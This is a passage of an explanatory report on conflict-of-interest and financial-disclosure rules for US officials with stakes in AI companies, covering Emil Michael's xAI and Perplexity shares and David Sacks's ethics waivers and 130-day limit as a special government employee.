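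In May 2022, after the Journal's earlier project, Congress took the opposite approach with judges and passed a law requiring them to post their stock trades online promptly.

### Does disclosure change what officials do?

The broadest evidence comes from *Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, LaPorta and colleagues, 2010), which covers the disclosure rules for members of parliament in 175 countries. About two-thirds had some disclosure law, but fewer than one-third made the disclosures public. Countries with public disclosure tended to have better government, including less corruption, but disclosure that only parliament could see had no such association.

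This is a correlation. Richer and more democratic countries with a free press also disclose more, and any of those traits could explain both the disclosure and the better government. Djankov and colleagues studied elected politicians, who can lose their seats if voters dislike what they read, while career officials face no election. Still, their distinction between public and internal disclosure matters in the United States, where officials filed more than 420,000 confidential reports and about 29,000 public ones in 2023, according to GAO.

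The Journal's work suggests that filing a report does not discourage many officials from owning stock that overlaps with their agency's work, since thousands owned such stock knowing that anyone could ask to see the form. News coverage sometimes had a larger effect. After the Journal reported on trading by the presidents of two regional Federal Reserve banks, both resigned, and in 2022 the Federal Reserve banned its senior officials from trading individual stocks and bonds.

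There is little direct evidence for opponents' claim that disclosure deters good people from joining the government. GAO reviewed four evaluations of the system from 1989 to 2013, and all of them recommended changes to the public reporting rules. The reporting thresholds date from 1978, and inflation has lowered their real value, so filers must list assets too small to matter. OGE cannot change this without Congress. These complaints concern the burden of filing, and GAO offers no figures on candidates who refused a job because of it. The number of public reports rose by 15 percent between 2014 and 2023, while the full-time workforce barely grew, but this doesn't show whether disclosure deters candidates, because an agency can fill a post after its first choice has declined.

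The Journal did find officials who left partly because of the rules. Mark Wu, a trade adviser in the Biden administration, reported that he and his wife owned between $1 million and $5 million of Amazon stock. Ethics officials told him to sell it or stay out of digital trade policy. Emails show that he kept working on general matters related to a digital trade agreement, although he said he had recused himself whenever Amazon was discussed. After his superiors gave him ten days to sell, he resigned, citing his mother's health and the effect of the rules on his wife's career. Bertoni also retired rather than sell, partly for tax reasons, according to his lawyer.

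Both men had already disclosed their holdings, and they left when they were told to sell. Making their reports confidential would not have helped, because the conflict-of-interest rules would still have applied. For a recruit from an AI lab whose wealth is mostly in the lab's shares, having to sell them is likely to be a bigger deterrent than having to disclose them.

### Reading the forms in 2025 and 2026

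The Journal's database covered filings only up to 2021, so ProPublica had to build a new collection for the second Trump administration. That collection has grown to more than 3,500 records on over 1,600 appointees, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Trump Team Financials*. Agencies failed to produce documents for about 1,200 other officials, AFRO reported. A White House spokeswoman responded to the project's findings by calling the administration "the most transparent" in history.

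The Campaign Legal Center (2025) had similar trouble. In July 2025 it asked OGE to investigate why ten agencies had not released ethics records on 117 officials. Most of the agencies had not acknowledged its requests. Some requests were only a few days old, but the Office of Personnel Management had left 24 unanswered for eight weeks.

Public disclosure depends on someone having the time to request and read the reports, and it works much better when the reports are searchable. It also depends on information from other sources. Reporters could connect an official's Microsoft shares to a government decision because Microsoft's stock has a public price, its lobbying is on record, and agencies publish notices about their contracts. A privately held company's shares have no market price, and a reader may have little besides the company's name and a wide range for the value of the holding.

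## Emil Michael's xAI and Perplexity shares: disclosing stakes in private companies

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, owned shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for almost eight months after he took office. During that time, the Pentagon announced two agreements with xAI. Michael reported the shares in 2025 and their sale in January 2026. His reports imply that the stake gained between $4 million and $24.5 million in value in less than a year, but they don't show who bought it or what he originally paid.

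Michael, a former Uber executive, is the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He manages the department's dealings with AI companies and played a leading role in its dispute with Anthropic. He also held a multimillion-dollar stake in Perplexity, a private company that makes an AI search engine.

### What Michael agreed to sell

A nominee for a Senate-confirmed post signs an ethics agreement, a letter listing the assets they will sell, the positions they will resign and the matters they will avoid. Michael's agreement, dated March 20, 2025, lists 33 holdings that he had to sell within 90 days of confirmation (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). Fourteen were shares in listed companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Most of the rest were private investment funds. Edwards (2025) reported in *Emil Michael Confirmed as DOD Under Secretary for Research & Engineering*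 that the Senate confirmed him on May 14. His deadline was therefore August 12.

The agreement let Michael keep shares in many private technology companies, including Perplexity and the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems, if he stayed out of matters that affected them. The Pentagon accepted that Cerebras might come up in his work, but decided that he did not have to sell because recusal would not "substantially limit" his ability to do the essential parts of his job.

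The agreement names neither xAI nor KQ Partners, the entity through which Michael held his xAI shares, although he reported the stake in his financial disclosure that month. It therefore set no deadline for selling the shares and contained no specific promise to avoid xAI matters. The only protection was a general promise at the start of the agreement, which repeats section 208, the criminal law on conflicts of interest. The agreement also mentions several holding companies that Michael owned, without listing their contents. KQ Partners may have belonged to one of them, but the published documents don't show whether it did.

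Michael also accepted a Pentagon rule that is stricter than the usual one-year impartiality rule. Section 1117 of the defense authorization act for 2022 bars Defense Department employees from specific-party matters involving an organization for two years after they leave a post there as an employee, officer or director. A recruit from an AI lab would therefore have to wait longer at the Pentagon than at the Commerce Department before working on such matters involving that lab.

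### The xAI shares, from disclosure to sale

Most of these dates come from IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, which drew on his ethics filings:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Michael reports an xAI stake worth $500,000 to $1 million |
| May 20 | He takes the oath of office |
| July | The Pentagon picks Grok, xAI's model, as one of four commercial AI tools for the military |
| August 12 | Deadline for selling the 33 listed holdings, which do not include xAI |
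| December 18 | OGE issues a certificate of divestiture for the xAI stake |
| December 22 | The Pentagon announces an agreement to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for 3 million military and civilian staff |
| January 9, 2026 | Michael sells the stake for $5 million to $25 million |

The smallest possible gain is $4 million, if the stake was worth $1 million in March 2025 and sold for five times that, $5 million. The largest is $24.5 million, if it was worth $500,000 and sold for fifty times that, $25 million. IBTimes UK put the gain at $24 million, which is close to the maximum.

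Even this range depends on what the first figure measured. Under the disclosure regulation, filers can report a good-faith estimate of an asset's market value or use another measure, such as the purchase price or the year-end book value of shares that don't trade publicly. For a company growing as fast as xAI, a price from a year or two earlier could be far below the current value.

Rozen (2026), reporting for Reuters, found a more extreme example in the filings of Kelly Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration. Loeffler had reported a stake in xAI worth between $1 million and $5 million as of January 3, 2025. xAI later merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. An analyst at the data company PitchBook estimated that the stake was worth between $7 million and $2.6 billion at the time of the offering. Public records show no financial relationship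 between her agency and either company, and she did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

The analyst's range is wide because it depends on when Loeffler invested as well as how much. The date would matter only if her form listed the price she paid. xAI's valuation rose by more than 7,000 percent between its first investment round and January 2025, so an early investor who reported the purchase price would have greatly understated the stake's value. If her form listed the market value in January 2025, the same calculation gives a range of roughly $7 million to $35 million.

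These numbers also allow a rough check on Michael's gain. They imply that xAI shares rose about sevenfold between January 2025 and the offering. The merger in February 2026 valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Gibson Dunn's *Robert Little Interviewed by The Texas Lawbook on Representing SpaceX* (2026), and the offering valued it at $1.77 trillion. The shares therefore rose about 1.4-fold after the merger and about fivefold before it. On that estimate, a stake worth $1 million in early 2025 would have sold for about $5 million in January 2026.

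Michael's reports don't show whether the value he gave in March 2025 was the current market value or based on an older price. If it was current, his gain was probably close to $4 million. If it was based on an older price, the stake may already have been worth several million dollars when he joined the government, and he could have sold it for much more than $5 million.

### How a certificate of divestiture works

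An official who has to sell shares that have risen sharply may face a large tax bill. The Code of Federal Regulations refers such officials to section 1043 of the tax code, which lets them postpone the tax. The process has four steps:

1. Before selling, the official applies for a certificate through the agency's ethics office. OGE can issue one if the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the conflict-of-interest rules, or if a congressional committee requires the sale for confirmation.
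2. The official sells the asset.
3. Within 60 days, the official puts the proceeds into US Treasury securities or diversified funds.
4. The official owes no capital gains tax on the reinvested gain until he or she sells the new investment.

Suppose an official paid $500,000 for shares in an AI lab and sells them for $10 million, a gain of $9.5 million. The top federal rate on that gain is 23.8 percent, which combines a 20 percent capital gains tax with a 3.8 percent tax on investment income. Without a certificate of divestiture, the official owes about $2.26 million and has about $7.74 million left to invest.

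With a certificate, the official can put the whole $10 million into a diversified fund. For tax purposes the fund counts as having cost only $500,000, so the official owes tax on the old gain when selling the fund. If the money grows by 6 percent a year either way and the official sells after five years, the certificate leaves about $10.3 million after tax, compared with $9.7 million without it. Postponing the tax is like getting an interest-free loan of the amount owed, and it is worth about $580,000.

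The benefit shrinks if the official doesn't reinvest everything. An official who put $8 million into the fund and kept $2 million would immediately owe $476,000 in tax on $2 million of the gain.

Outsiders cannot calculate what Michael's certificate was worth to him without knowing what he paid for his shares. If he paid about what he reported in March 2025, qualified for the long-term rate and reinvested everything, the certificate postponed roughly $950,000 to $5.8 million in federal tax. The certificates contain little information. Those that the Office of Government Ethics issued to another official in August 2025, published as *Certificate of Divestiture* (2025), have spaces for a number, a date, the official's name and a list of assets.

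A certificate helps the government because officials who can postpone the tax have less reason to resist selling. But it doesn't let an official work on matters affecting the asset before the sale. Michael still owned the xAI shares when the Pentagon announced its agreement on December 22, so section 208 barred him from taking part in it unless he had a waiver.

The certificate shows that by December OGE considered the sale necessary for Michael to comply with the rules, although his published agreement in March had not required it. The published papers do not explain what changed. The certificate is not a finding that Michael did anything wrong.

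### Did Michael have to stay out of the xAI agreements?

Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told reporters that the arrangement "sounds pretty weird". He said no decent ethics lawyer would let a Defense Department official keep AI stock while working on AI matters, because the risk of breaking criminal law would be very high. The Pentagon did not answer specific questions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claims otherwise were false.

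Both statements could be true, because owning the shares was legal but taking part in the agreements might not have been. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), an official can take part in a matter by deciding, approving, recommending or advising on it, or by directly supervising a subordinate's work on it. Being responsible for the subject is not enough. A single approval at a critical step can count.

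An agreement with xAI plainly affects xAI, so whether Michael complied with the law depends mainly on what he did. If he recused himself and someone else negotiated and approved both agreements, he complied. If he approved either one without a waiver, he probably broke the law, whatever his motive. His job makes involvement plausible, but neither his title nor his disclosure report proves it. Emails, calendars or a written recusal could show whether he took part.

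Michael may have had trouble selling his xAI shares sooner. While SpaceX was private, it controlled when shareholders could sell and how much, according to NDTV's description of an ethics waiver for a former SpaceX engineer. xAI may have had similar rules. Such limits could explain the delay of almost eight months, but they would not have relaxed his duty to stay out of official matters involving xAI. He sold about three weeks before xAI's merger with SpaceX, so he missed the later growth.

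The Pentagon had handled another official's private shares differently. The Intercept (2025) reported that Michael Obadal, the nominee for under secretary of the Army, planned to keep his stock in his former employer Anduril, a private arms maker with billions of dollars in Army contracts. Painter called the plan "unheard of" for a presidential appointee in the Defense Department. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks* that Obadal then asked to revise his ethics agreement and promised to give up all his Anduril equity. He took office the following month, so an official can deal with a private stake before starting work.

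### Perplexity and the dispute with Anthropic

The dispute was over limits on how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Michael accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex", according to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026).

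On a podcast in March 2026, Michael said that after a US raid on Venezuela in early January, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether Anthropic's AI had been used. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael worried that the company could cut off a system the military relied on. Its model, Claude, was the only one authorized for classified work at the time. Michael took the problem to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and approached OpenAI, which reached a deal. The Pentagon also brought in xAI. Michael said "I'm not biased" about the suppliers and that he wanted all of them on the same terms to have a backup. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) also reported that President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors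 from using it for military work.

The news site The Lever then drew attention to Michael's Perplexity shares and argued that he might have a financial incentive to steer contracts toward certain AI companies. The article also appeared in Jacobin as *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival*. Michael owned between $2 million and $10 million of Perplexity stock and had served on the company's board, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons*. Perplexity had no direct contract with the Pentagon, but it had an agreement to offer its search engine to all federal agencies.

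Part of Michael's Perplexity stake was unvested when he was nominated. His ethics agreement said that the company could either buy those shares back for no more than he had paid or let him keep them.

Michael's stake in Perplexity matters under section 208 only if the action against Anthropic had a "direct and predictable" effect on Perplexity. The size of the effect doesn't matter, but the regulation excludes effects that depend on speculative later events. Perplexity competes with Anthropic for users and could gain government business if Anthropic lost it, but it would have needed new contracts to benefit, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI and xAI. Perplexity also uses other companies' models, including Claude, so harm to Anthropic could hurt its product. On these facts a criminal violation would be hard to prove, though an official with millions of dollars in one AI company was bound to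 attract suspicion when he campaigned against another.

His former xAI shares were more closely connected to the dispute, because xAI gained access to classified work as the Pentagon looked for alternatives to Claude. He sold those shares on January 9, before the dispute became public but a few days after the raid that led to it. The dates don't show whether he still owned them when he first went to Hegseth.

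Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation. At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Rita Lin described it as "an attempt to cripple Anthropic", and Gizmodo reported that she seemed inclined to side with the company. The case is about the government's reasons and powers, so a ruling for Anthropic would not by itself show that Michael had a conflict of interest.

Michael sold his Perplexity shares in June 2026, which ended his financial interest but didn't undo any conflict in the earlier months. If he was a director of the company, as Gizmodo reported, the Pentagon's two-year rule should also bar him from working on Perplexity's contracts until May 2027.

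His influence over AI companies has since grown. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that in October he sat on Trump's "super intelligence" task force and threatened to use export controls and other powers against companies that didn't cooperate. Export controls aimed at a few AI labs could fall under section 208 even if they named no company, because they would affect a distinct group.

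### What outsiders can find out about listed and private companies

The disclosure form asks for much the same information about both kinds of company. The difference is in what a reader can find elsewhere.

| What a reader may want to know | Listed company | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | Available every trading day | Known only from occasional funding rounds, private sales and press reports |
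| Owners | Directors, top executives and holders of more than 5 percent report their stakes; most smaller holders stay anonymous | No general duty to publish a list |
| Who bought an official's shares | Usually unknown, but the buyer pays the market price | Usually unknown, and the two sides may negotiate the price |
| Revenue and profit | Quarterly results and audited annual accounts | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
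| Government contracts | Federal spending records, plus the company's own reports on important customers | Federal spending records, usually without company reports to compare them with |
| Shares held through a fund or other entity | If the form names the company, a reader can look up its price | Even if the form names the company, the entity's terms and other investors may be unknown |

Federal spending records can omit classified work for either kind of company. They may also omit an AI model that the government gets through another contractor, such as Palantir.

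The buyer's identity matters more when the company is private. Buyers on a stock exchange don't know who is selling, so they can't overpay as a favor. In a private sale, someone with business before an agency could pay an official more than the shares are worth, and the disclosure report would show only a sale within a broad range. There is no evidence that this happened when Michael sold his xAI shares, but his report doesn't contain enough information to rule it out. A rule requiring officials to name the buyer and the price per share would provide that information.

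Entities such as KQ Partners also make shares harder to find. Steve Witkoff, a presidential envoy, reported $1 million to $5 million in 3G Investors LLC, whose only reported holding was SpaceX. Loeffler's first xAI investment was in a fund that owned nothing else. Both officials named the underlying company, but a search limited to fund names would miss it. The Wall Street Journal's database, described in the previous section, matched holdings to a list of publicly traded companies, so it would have missed even direct stakes in xAI or Perplexity.

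Private sales may also take longer to appear. NDTV reported that executive-branch officials must disclose sales of listed stocks within 45 days, but not sales of private holdings. A private sale in January might therefore not appear until an annual report due in May of the following year. Some members of Congress do report private trades sooner. Representative McClain of Michigan reported on January 7 that her spouse had bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of private xAI stock on December 15 (McClain, 2026). Her filing doesn't give the number of shares, the price per share or the seller.

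### Why the exemption for small holdings excludes private shares

The conflict-of-interest rule is stricter for private shares than for listed ones because the $15,000 exemption covers only publicly traded securities. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) raised that limit from $5,000 in 2002, according to its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). Under the regulation, company shares count as publicly traded only if the company has registered them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and they trade on a stock exchange.

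Private shares meet neither condition, so no holding is small enough to be exempt. An official with $14,000 of Microsoft stock may help choose Microsoft for a contract, unless the agency has a stricter rule, but an official with even $500 of stock in a private AI lab needs a waiver to help choose that lab. A stake in a private fund that invests in a lab isn't exempt either, because the separate exemptions for funds cover registered mutual funds and similar investments.

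This difference makes some sense, because an ethics officer can check a $15,000 limit against a stock price, but the value of a private stake may be a guess. Private shares can also multiply in value between funding rounds. The exemption didn't matter for Michael, whose stakes were far larger than $15,000.

Obadal's later purchase shows how a stock market listing relaxes the rule. NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor* reports that he bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock on the day the company went public. An Army spokesman said the shares were worth well below the exemption's limit and that Obadal had not dealt with SpaceX, which holds no Army contracts. If Obadal had owned the same stake a day earlier, while SpaceX was private, he would have had to stay out of any decision affecting the company. Dylan Hedtler-Gaudette of the Project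 on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that officials shouldn't invest at all in companies that do business with their agencies.

### What changes when an AI lab goes public

xAI is already part of a listed company. SpaceX shares opened at $150 on June 12, 2026, and traded at $162 on July 2, Quartz (2026) reported. From then on, anyone could follow the percentage change in an official's stake, even without knowing how many shares the official owned. If the price doubled after a government decision, a stake worth $1 million to $5 million beforehand would have gained between $1 million and $5 million.

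A stock market listing doesn't make everything about a lab public, particularly when the lab belongs to a larger company. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that SpaceX's offering papers didn't mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The group said the departures should have led SpaceX to examine the value of xAI's assets.

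Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Such a public filing must include audited accounts, the main risks to the business, large shareholders, the holdings of directors and top executives, and significant dealings between the company and its insiders. An ethics officer can use the filing to judge how much the company depends on government customers and whether a policy would affect its profits. Before the filing, the officer would have had to rely mainly on press reports and what the company chose to share.

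The filing doesn't have to name employees or outside investors with small stakes, even if one of them is a government official. A $5 million stake is well below 5 percent of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the public would still find it mainly through the official's own disclosure report. Details of classified work also stay secret, and a filing alone doesn't give the shares a daily price.

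Filing doesn't bring Anthropic shares under the $15,000 exemption either. An official who owns $10,000 of them must stay out of matters affecting the company until the shares are registered and trading on an exchange. The official can then rely on the exemption, so the rule on small stakes loosens when the public has more information about the company. Early investors and employees often have to wait about six months after an offering to sell, so an official with a larger stake might still need to recuse for some time.

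The same test applies to OpenAI. A company planning to go public can first submit its filing to the SEC confidentially, but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Neither step makes the shares publicly traded. Until OpenAI's shares trade on an exchange, an official who owns any of them cannot use the exemption for small holdings, and readers of the official's report have no market price to check it against.

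## David Sacks and staff on loan: serving in government while keeping outside ties

David Sacks advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while Georgetown University paid his salary. Federal law allows both arrangements. In 2025, executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI became Army Reserve officers while keeping their jobs.

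Cooling-off periods do little about people who work inside and outside government at the same time, because the waiting time starts only when they leave government. The main safeguard is section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, but an official's own agency can waive it, as the White House did twice for Sacks.

### What changes for a special government employee

Sacks was a special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 for outside experts who work for the government part-time. They perform temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

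The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) counts every day on which the person receives government pay or does more than trivial work, according to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) published. A two-hour call on a Sunday therefore counts as a full day. Before the appointment begins, the hiring agency estimates how many days the person will work. If it made the estimate in good faith and the work takes longer than expected, the person keeps the status until the 365 days are over, so working a 131st day is not in itself a violation.

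| Rule | Ordinary employee | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pay for government work (section 209) | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Representing others before the government while in office (sections 203 and 205) | Forbidden in nearly all matters | Forbidden only in specific-party matters that the person has worked on or, after more than 60 days of service in a year, that are pending at the person's agency |
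| Conflicts of interest (section 208) | Applies | Applies, with an extra kind of waiver for members of advisory committees |
| One-year ban on lobbying the former agency (section 207(c)) | Applies to senior employees | Applies to senior employees who served at least 60 days in their last year |
| Financial disclosure | Form 278e for senior officials, Form 450 for many others | Usually Form 450; Form 278e for those in highly paid positions who serve more than 60 days |
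| Certificate of divestiture, which postpones capital gains tax | Available | Not available |

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab advises the Commerce Department for 50 days. The lab can keep paying her throughout. While she serves, section 208 treats the lab's financial interests as her own, so she may not help draft an AI rule that would directly affect the lab unless she has a waiver or an exemption. The day after her appointment ends, she can lobby the department for the lab, except on matters she handled there that involved specific parties.

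Sacks had the same problem on a much larger scale, since he and his firm had invested in hundreds of technology companies.

### The reasoning in the two waivers

Sacks worked at PayPal in its early years and sold a later company, Yammer, to Microsoft for $1.2 billion. When Trump's team asked him to join the administration, he agreed on the condition that he could keep working at Craft. "It's exactly what I requested," he said of the arrangement, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The government did not pay him.

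To get an ordinary waiver, an official must first disclose the financial interest. The person responsible for the appointment must then decide in writing that it is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. The White House counsel, David Warrington, granted Sacks a waiver for crypto on March 5, 2025. His reasoning had four parts:

1. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. They had owned Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies as well as shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood, as Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported.
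2. Sacks's remaining stakes in private crypto companies, which are hard to sell, came to less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets. BitGo, which stores digital assets for customers, made up about 2.5 percent, and the software developer Lightning Labs 1.1 percent.
3. Sacks's work could change the value of these stakes, but they were too small a part of his wealth to be likely to influence him.
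4. The waiver covered only "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, a phrase that The Lever quoted from the memo.

Sacks could therefore help write rules for all cryptocurrency issuers. He could not rely on the waiver to work on a contract with BitGo or an enforcement case against it, because those matters involve specific parties.

According to the Times, Sacks received his AI waiver in March too, but Axios (2025) reported that the White House did not post it online until June 13. In May, before the public could read the waiver's terms, Sacks flew to the Middle East and struck a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates.

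The White House used much the same reasoning in the AI waiver as it had for crypto. Sacks was giving up stakes in companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI. He had sold or started selling "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that could raise conflict-of-interest concerns, and the White House considered the rest too small to influence him.

Neither waiver gave the dollar value of what he kept. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) quotes Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, as saying that 3.8 percent might be acceptable for a law professor, but that 3.8 percent of Sacks's assets "is a heck of a lot of money". If his investments were worth $1 billion, for example, 3.8 percent would be $38 million.

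OGE's regulation tells agencies to compare an interest with the official's total assets, which makes some sense, because a billionaire has less reason than a law professor to skew a policy for $50,000. But the regulation also lists the interest's dollar value, when it can be estimated, and Clark pointed out that agencies should consider potential profit. That matters for venture capital, where a few investments may produce most of the gains. A stake worth 2.5 percent of an investor's assets in March could be worth far more after a stock market listing.

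BitGo filed for such a listing in September 2025. Two months earlier, Congress had passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to hold a constant price of $1. Sacks had worked to get it through Congress, and BitGo advertised that its services fit the new rules. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, a stake worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation, though Sacks's own share was smaller. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be true, but he needed the waiver even for a law that benefited the whole industry.

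### How "over 99 percent" and 449 stakes fit together

The Times went through Sacks's filings and counted 708 technology investments that he still held directly or through Craft. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. The White House had classified only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although those companies advertised AI products on their websites.

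The White House gave a percentage of the holdings it regarded as possible conflicts, while the newspaper counted companies, including some that the White House did not regard as AI companies. Suppose an investor with $300 million in large AI companies and $30 million spread over 438 software startups sells $298 million of the AI holdings. She can truthfully say that she has sold over 99 percent of her AI holdings, but she has sold only about 90 percent of the whole portfolio and still has a stake in every startup.

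The classification therefore matters. The White House argued that many of the software companies did not use AI "in their core business in any material way", but conceded that many probably would in the future. Some of its labels are hard to defend, since 41 of the companies have AI in their names. The waiver listed the data company Palantir as "software as a service", but Palantir's website offers "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision".

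The newspaper's test, by contrast, was broad. Hundreds of ordinary software companies now advertise some AI feature, and a national AI policy may barely affect them. The count also doesn't distinguish small stakes from large ones, or Sacks's share of Craft's holdings from that of the firm's other investors. Nor does it show how many of the holdings are legal conflicts, which require a direct and predictable effect on the company.

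The effect is easier to see for a few of the defense companies. Sacks helped draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promoted American production of autonomous drones. He had stakes in Anduril, Firestorm Labs and Swarm Aero, which make drones and other military products. In September, Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract for night vision goggles that use AI. The company said it had worked with the Army before the plan and had won the contract because of its founder's skill. Hoffman said it was an "obvious idea" to include the military use of AI in the plan.

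The chip deal with the Emirates is a weaker example. Analysts thought Nvidia could earn up to $200 billion from it, and some White House officials feared China would get access to the chips. But Hoffman said none of Sacks's holdings benefited. If so, Sacks didn't need a waiver to negotiate the deal, whatever the merits of the policy.

### Did the job cost him money?

On his podcast *All-In*, Sacks said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". Haider (2026) reported in *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI* that these investments included xAI and the chip startup Groq, which later reached a licensing agreement with Nvidia.

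The claim is plausible. By the rough estimate in the previous section, xAI's shares rose about fivefold between January 2025 and the company's merger with SpaceX. As a special government employee, Sacks also couldn't get the certificate of divestiture that let Emil Michael postpone his tax. But the waivers don't give the dates or prices of his sales, or the value of what he kept, so outsiders can't work out whether he gained or lost overall. A public disclosure report would at least have put each remaining stake in a value range. In May 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to OGE that his report had not become available (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

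Sacks also said that OGE had approved his waivers and "concluded that I did not have any conflicts", according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. Hoffman said only that OGE had determined Sacks should sell his shares in certain types of AI companies but not others. Sacks's statement is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver, since an official without a conflict doesn't need one. In that waiver, the White House wrote that it had consulted OGE but that the decision belonged to the agency, in this case the White House. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier. By May its acting director was Jamieson Greer, who also served as Trump's trade representative.

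Clark compared the waivers to "a presidential pardon in advance" and told Loizos that no one would be able to prosecute Sacks. An official who fully discloses an interest and stays within a valid waiver does not break section 208, even if critics think the agency should have refused to grant it.

Other checks still applied. A source close to Sacks told Loizos that Craft had to clear every AI or crypto investment with White House ethics staff. Special government employees also remain subject to the rule against using public office for private gain. That rule nearly became an issue in July 2025, when *All-In* asked sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at an AI summit with Trump. Two people told the Times that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, intervened to stop the podcast from being the only host. Hoffman said the reception never took place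 and that *All-In* lost money on the event.

### The dispute over the 130 days

In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on May 29 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on July 25 if he had worked every business day. Craft had said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days when he did government work.

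Before taking the job, Sacks had said he would spend half his time in Washington. That is about 130 weekdays a year, which would already bring him to the limit. If he also took a long call with officials on some of his California days, he would exceed it. The lawmakers therefore asked whether he held meetings or answered official emails in California, and requested a list of every day he had worked. No such list appears to have become public.

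The number of days Sacks worked mattered because he had a salary at Craft. Congress let special government employees accept outside pay on the understanding that they would serve only briefly. If the White House had expected from the start that Sacks would work more than 130 days, it should not have made him a special government employee.

On March 26, 2026, Sacks said he was leaving the post. "I had 130 days, we've now used up that time," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in Crypto News Australia's *US Crypto Czar Steps Down, Transitions to Broader Advisory Role*. Mitchell (2026) noted in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks had not served the days consecutively.

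By then, about 430 days had passed since the inauguration. Working 130 of them would average slightly more than two days a week, which is possible for someone who divided his time as he described. His explanation is still odd, because the limit applies to any period of 365 days, so by late March 2026 the days he worked in the first two months of 2025 no longer counted. The White House could also have appointed him for another year if it expected him to stay within the limit.

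### The move to the advisory council

Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), published the day before Sacks stepped down, lists the council's first members, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Reuters reported that Sacks expected to make recommendations on technologies beyond AI. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, counts 12 of the 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

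Advisory committees have looser conflict rules because the government often wants advice from people who work in the field. Most members who serve as individual experts are special government employees. An OGE exemption lets such a member work on a general policy matter that affects his or her outside employer, as long as it doesn't affect that employer differently from others in the industry. The exemption does not cover stock in the employer, but the appointing official can grant a waiver for it if the government's need for the member's advice outweighs the conflict. Even a member with a very large interest can qualify for this waiver, whereas under the ordinary test that Sacks faced in 2025, the White House had to find that his interests were insubstantial.

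The council can only advise, and Sacks no longer holds an office that manages AI policy. But he doesn't seem to have lost much influence. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Sacks's firm, Craft, according to a company filing described in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). Federal ethics rules do not restrict the political work of an adviser's business partners.

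### Ben Buchanan and the donor behind his employer

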